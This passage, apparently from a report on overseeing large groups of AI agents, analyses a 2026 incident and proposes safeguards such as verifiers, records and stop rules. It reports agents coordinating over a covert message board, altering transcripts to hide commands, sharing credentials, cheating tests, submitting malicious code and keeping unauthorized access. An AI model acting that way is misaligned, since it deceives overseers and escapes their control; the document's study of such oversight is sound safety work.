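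Long chains make this harder because the person who started the work cannot audit every agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice its owner would have to accept the liability. When one company owns all the agents, it bears the loss whichever agent accepts liability, so only stopping to ask a human makes a difference.

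Courts and legislatures have so far placed responsibility on people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law settles how five firms should share a loss that all their agents contributed to.

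Inside a company, blame can fall on someone who had little control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding a human to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. A manager who approves hundreds of actions an hour, with a few seconds for each, is in roughly that position.

### How much a person can read

Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the July 2026 incident at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. The 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes search would take 7,500 hours. About 85 people would have had to read without a break for the 88 hours the search ran to keep up with it. Ten seconds is also optimistic, because Wijk and colleagues found the July messages, which were full of abbreviations and invented names, hard to understand without knowing what each agent had been doing.

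Overseers therefore have to sample, read summaries or rely on other agents. A random sample is good at finding common behavior. If one message in 1,000 mentions cheating, a person who reads 3,000 messages, which takes a little over eight hours, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. But the same sample has only a 4% chance of including one particular message out of 70,000, such as the post that shared working Hugging Face credentials. For rare events like this, software has to select the messages that people read. A simple program can flag any message that contains something formatted like an access key.

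Requests for approval also use up people's attention. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval once an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each request, the company needs eight or nine people who do nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers who receive too many requests to start approving them by habit. They recommend letting routine, reversible steps go ahead without approval and interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Somebody then has to decide which steps are routine, and an agent with a narrow task may not know. Tomašev and colleagues also call it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee, but they give no number.

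### When investigators relied on AI analysts

The July investigation is an example of people delegating the reading. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 65,000 hours, or about 31 working years, to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often started large trees of further agents. OpenAI provided the computing for free, worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading those pages alone would take more than 33 hours, assuming 500 words a page. The writing was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to accept much of the analysis without checking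 it.

Wijk and colleagues took some time to catch a number of the analysts' errors, and they expect that others remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better prompts helped somewhat.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a code repository. A second analyst thought the first analyst might have overstated how concerning this was, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, although the board had no authority to approve anything.

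GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though it could still have misread the transcripts. Two different models could read the same transcripts and send their disagreements to a person. As with Cursor's stacked reviews, this would help only if the models made different mistakes. The investigators could also have planted known events in a few transcripts to measure how many the analysts missed.

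Even so, the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had without AI, and when it mattered, a person could check the analysts' findings by opening the transcript behind a claim. Analysts that give conclusions without citing the underlying messages would be much harder to supervise.

### Owners, records and message boards

The simplest measure is to name an owner for each task. The July agents' own rules about ownership sometimes worked, but nothing enforced them. An agent that owns a task can also disappear, as the attack's coordinators did. Each task should therefore also have a human owner, and the harness should enforce limits on who may change what. No experiment has isolated the effect of ownership. Li and colleagues' AutoSwarm gave every piece of work an owner, but most of its gain seems to have come from the reviews.

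A record of who assigned what makes it possible to trace a bad instruction. To find out how many agents had received work originating from one coordinator, the investigators had to reconstruct the assignments of 30 sampled agents. If the harness had stored the source of every assignment, a database query could have covered all 1,200. Such records are useful after a failure, but there is little evidence that they prevent one.

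The agents must also be unable to alter the record. Some agents in the July incident learned to run one command while their transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Giving agents an official message board lets people see how they coordinate. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature, released as a preview in November 2026, that lets named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared board while a verifier checks their work. The feature resembles in some ways what the July agents built for themselves, but the user knows about it. Google has not published a comparison with agents that have no board, so it is unknown whether the board helps people catch problems.

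A readable message board offers no protection if nobody acts on what it shows. In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) criticize OpenAI for failing over two months to detect and respond to near-English messages on its own systems. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not recognize its significance in early July.

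### Verifiers, spending limits and stop rules

Of these measures, independent verifiers have the best evidence behind them. Lean's check of the Navier–Stokes proof is one example. Google uses the same principle in /teamwork, which it announced on November 13, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Antigravity* that several agents try solutions in parallel, and a proof checker, simulator or set of tests decides which ones work. Each agent gets only the files and tools it needs. When agents translate a large program, they can start on a module only after the modules it depends on compile, and their code must pass the original tests, unchanged. These rules are meant to stop agents from replacing a difficult module with a placeholder or rewriting a test they fail.

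Fixed tests do not rule out cheating, though. Agents in Vaid's experiments cheated without changing the faulty test. Tests that agents cannot see, like those Cursor used for its database, are harder to cheat on in this way. A verifier also checks only what somebody thought to specify, so it would not detect a worker copying customers' names while fixing a file format.

A spending limit reliably caps costs if the harness applies it to the whole group, but it is less useful against misconduct. When recruiters on the July board wanted agents for risky experiments, they sought out those with little budget left, so an agent close to its limit may need more supervision.

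Rules for stopping a run should be clear before anything goes wrong. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their activity crashed the store. A rule requiring a pause after any unauthorized network access would have taken this decision away from staff who did not yet see how serious the activity was.

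A rule that stops every agent at the first alarm disrupts more work as a group grows. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of agents each day, it would raise about ten false alarms a day in a group of 10,000, and runs would rarely finish. The harness could instead stop only the flagged agent and all the agents under it. This is easy in a hierarchy, but the July agents had no fixed superiors, and an attack could continue after any one of them stopped.

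### Well-behaved models or a well-designed environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue for investing as seriously in the environment that agents share as in aligning each model (training it to act on human values). They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten bring in the day's only catch. If the harbor keeps rewarding those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law accept that training safe models remains essential, but they expect any open environment to include some badly trained or deliberately harmful agents.

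The case for restricting what agents can access, rather than relying on training, gets stronger as the group grows. More agents means more chances that one of them finds a proof, but it also makes it likely that at least one will do something dangerous. Training would have to make such behavior extraordinarily rare, whereas removing the agents' access to a system protects it from all of them at once.

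The best argument for training the models themselves is that nobody can foresee every channel agents might use to communicate. OpenAI did not expect its agents to use a store for software packages as a message board. An agent that recognizes it has no right to use such a channel is safe even where the designers failed to block it. It would also know who may give it instructions. Leech and Fraser argue that the July agents treated the board as an authority apparently equal to their developers. Better-trained agents would have read the same messages as suggestions from strangers.

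In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) makes a different case for looking beyond individual agents, arguing that the July agents formed a tribe with norms, shared ideals and lasting institutions. Morris considers this a more powerful form of cooperation than a swarm, in which each member follows its neighbors. The signed messages and the agents that gave up their own tasks fit the description of a tribe. But few of the agents the investigators sampled said they joined the attack to help the group, so most may have joined because they expected to benefit themselves.

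Vaid's experiments support both sides. In the same environment, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But in another experiment, removing one sentence from the instructions prevented most of the cheating, with no change to the model.

After the incident, OpenAI planned to strengthen containment and monitoring and also to change how it trains its models. A company that owns all its agents can do both and has little reason to choose between them. The disagreement matters more when agents belong to different companies. The operator of a marketplace cannot retrain the agents that visit it, but it can limit what they may do there, require them to identify their owners, and exclude those that break the rules.
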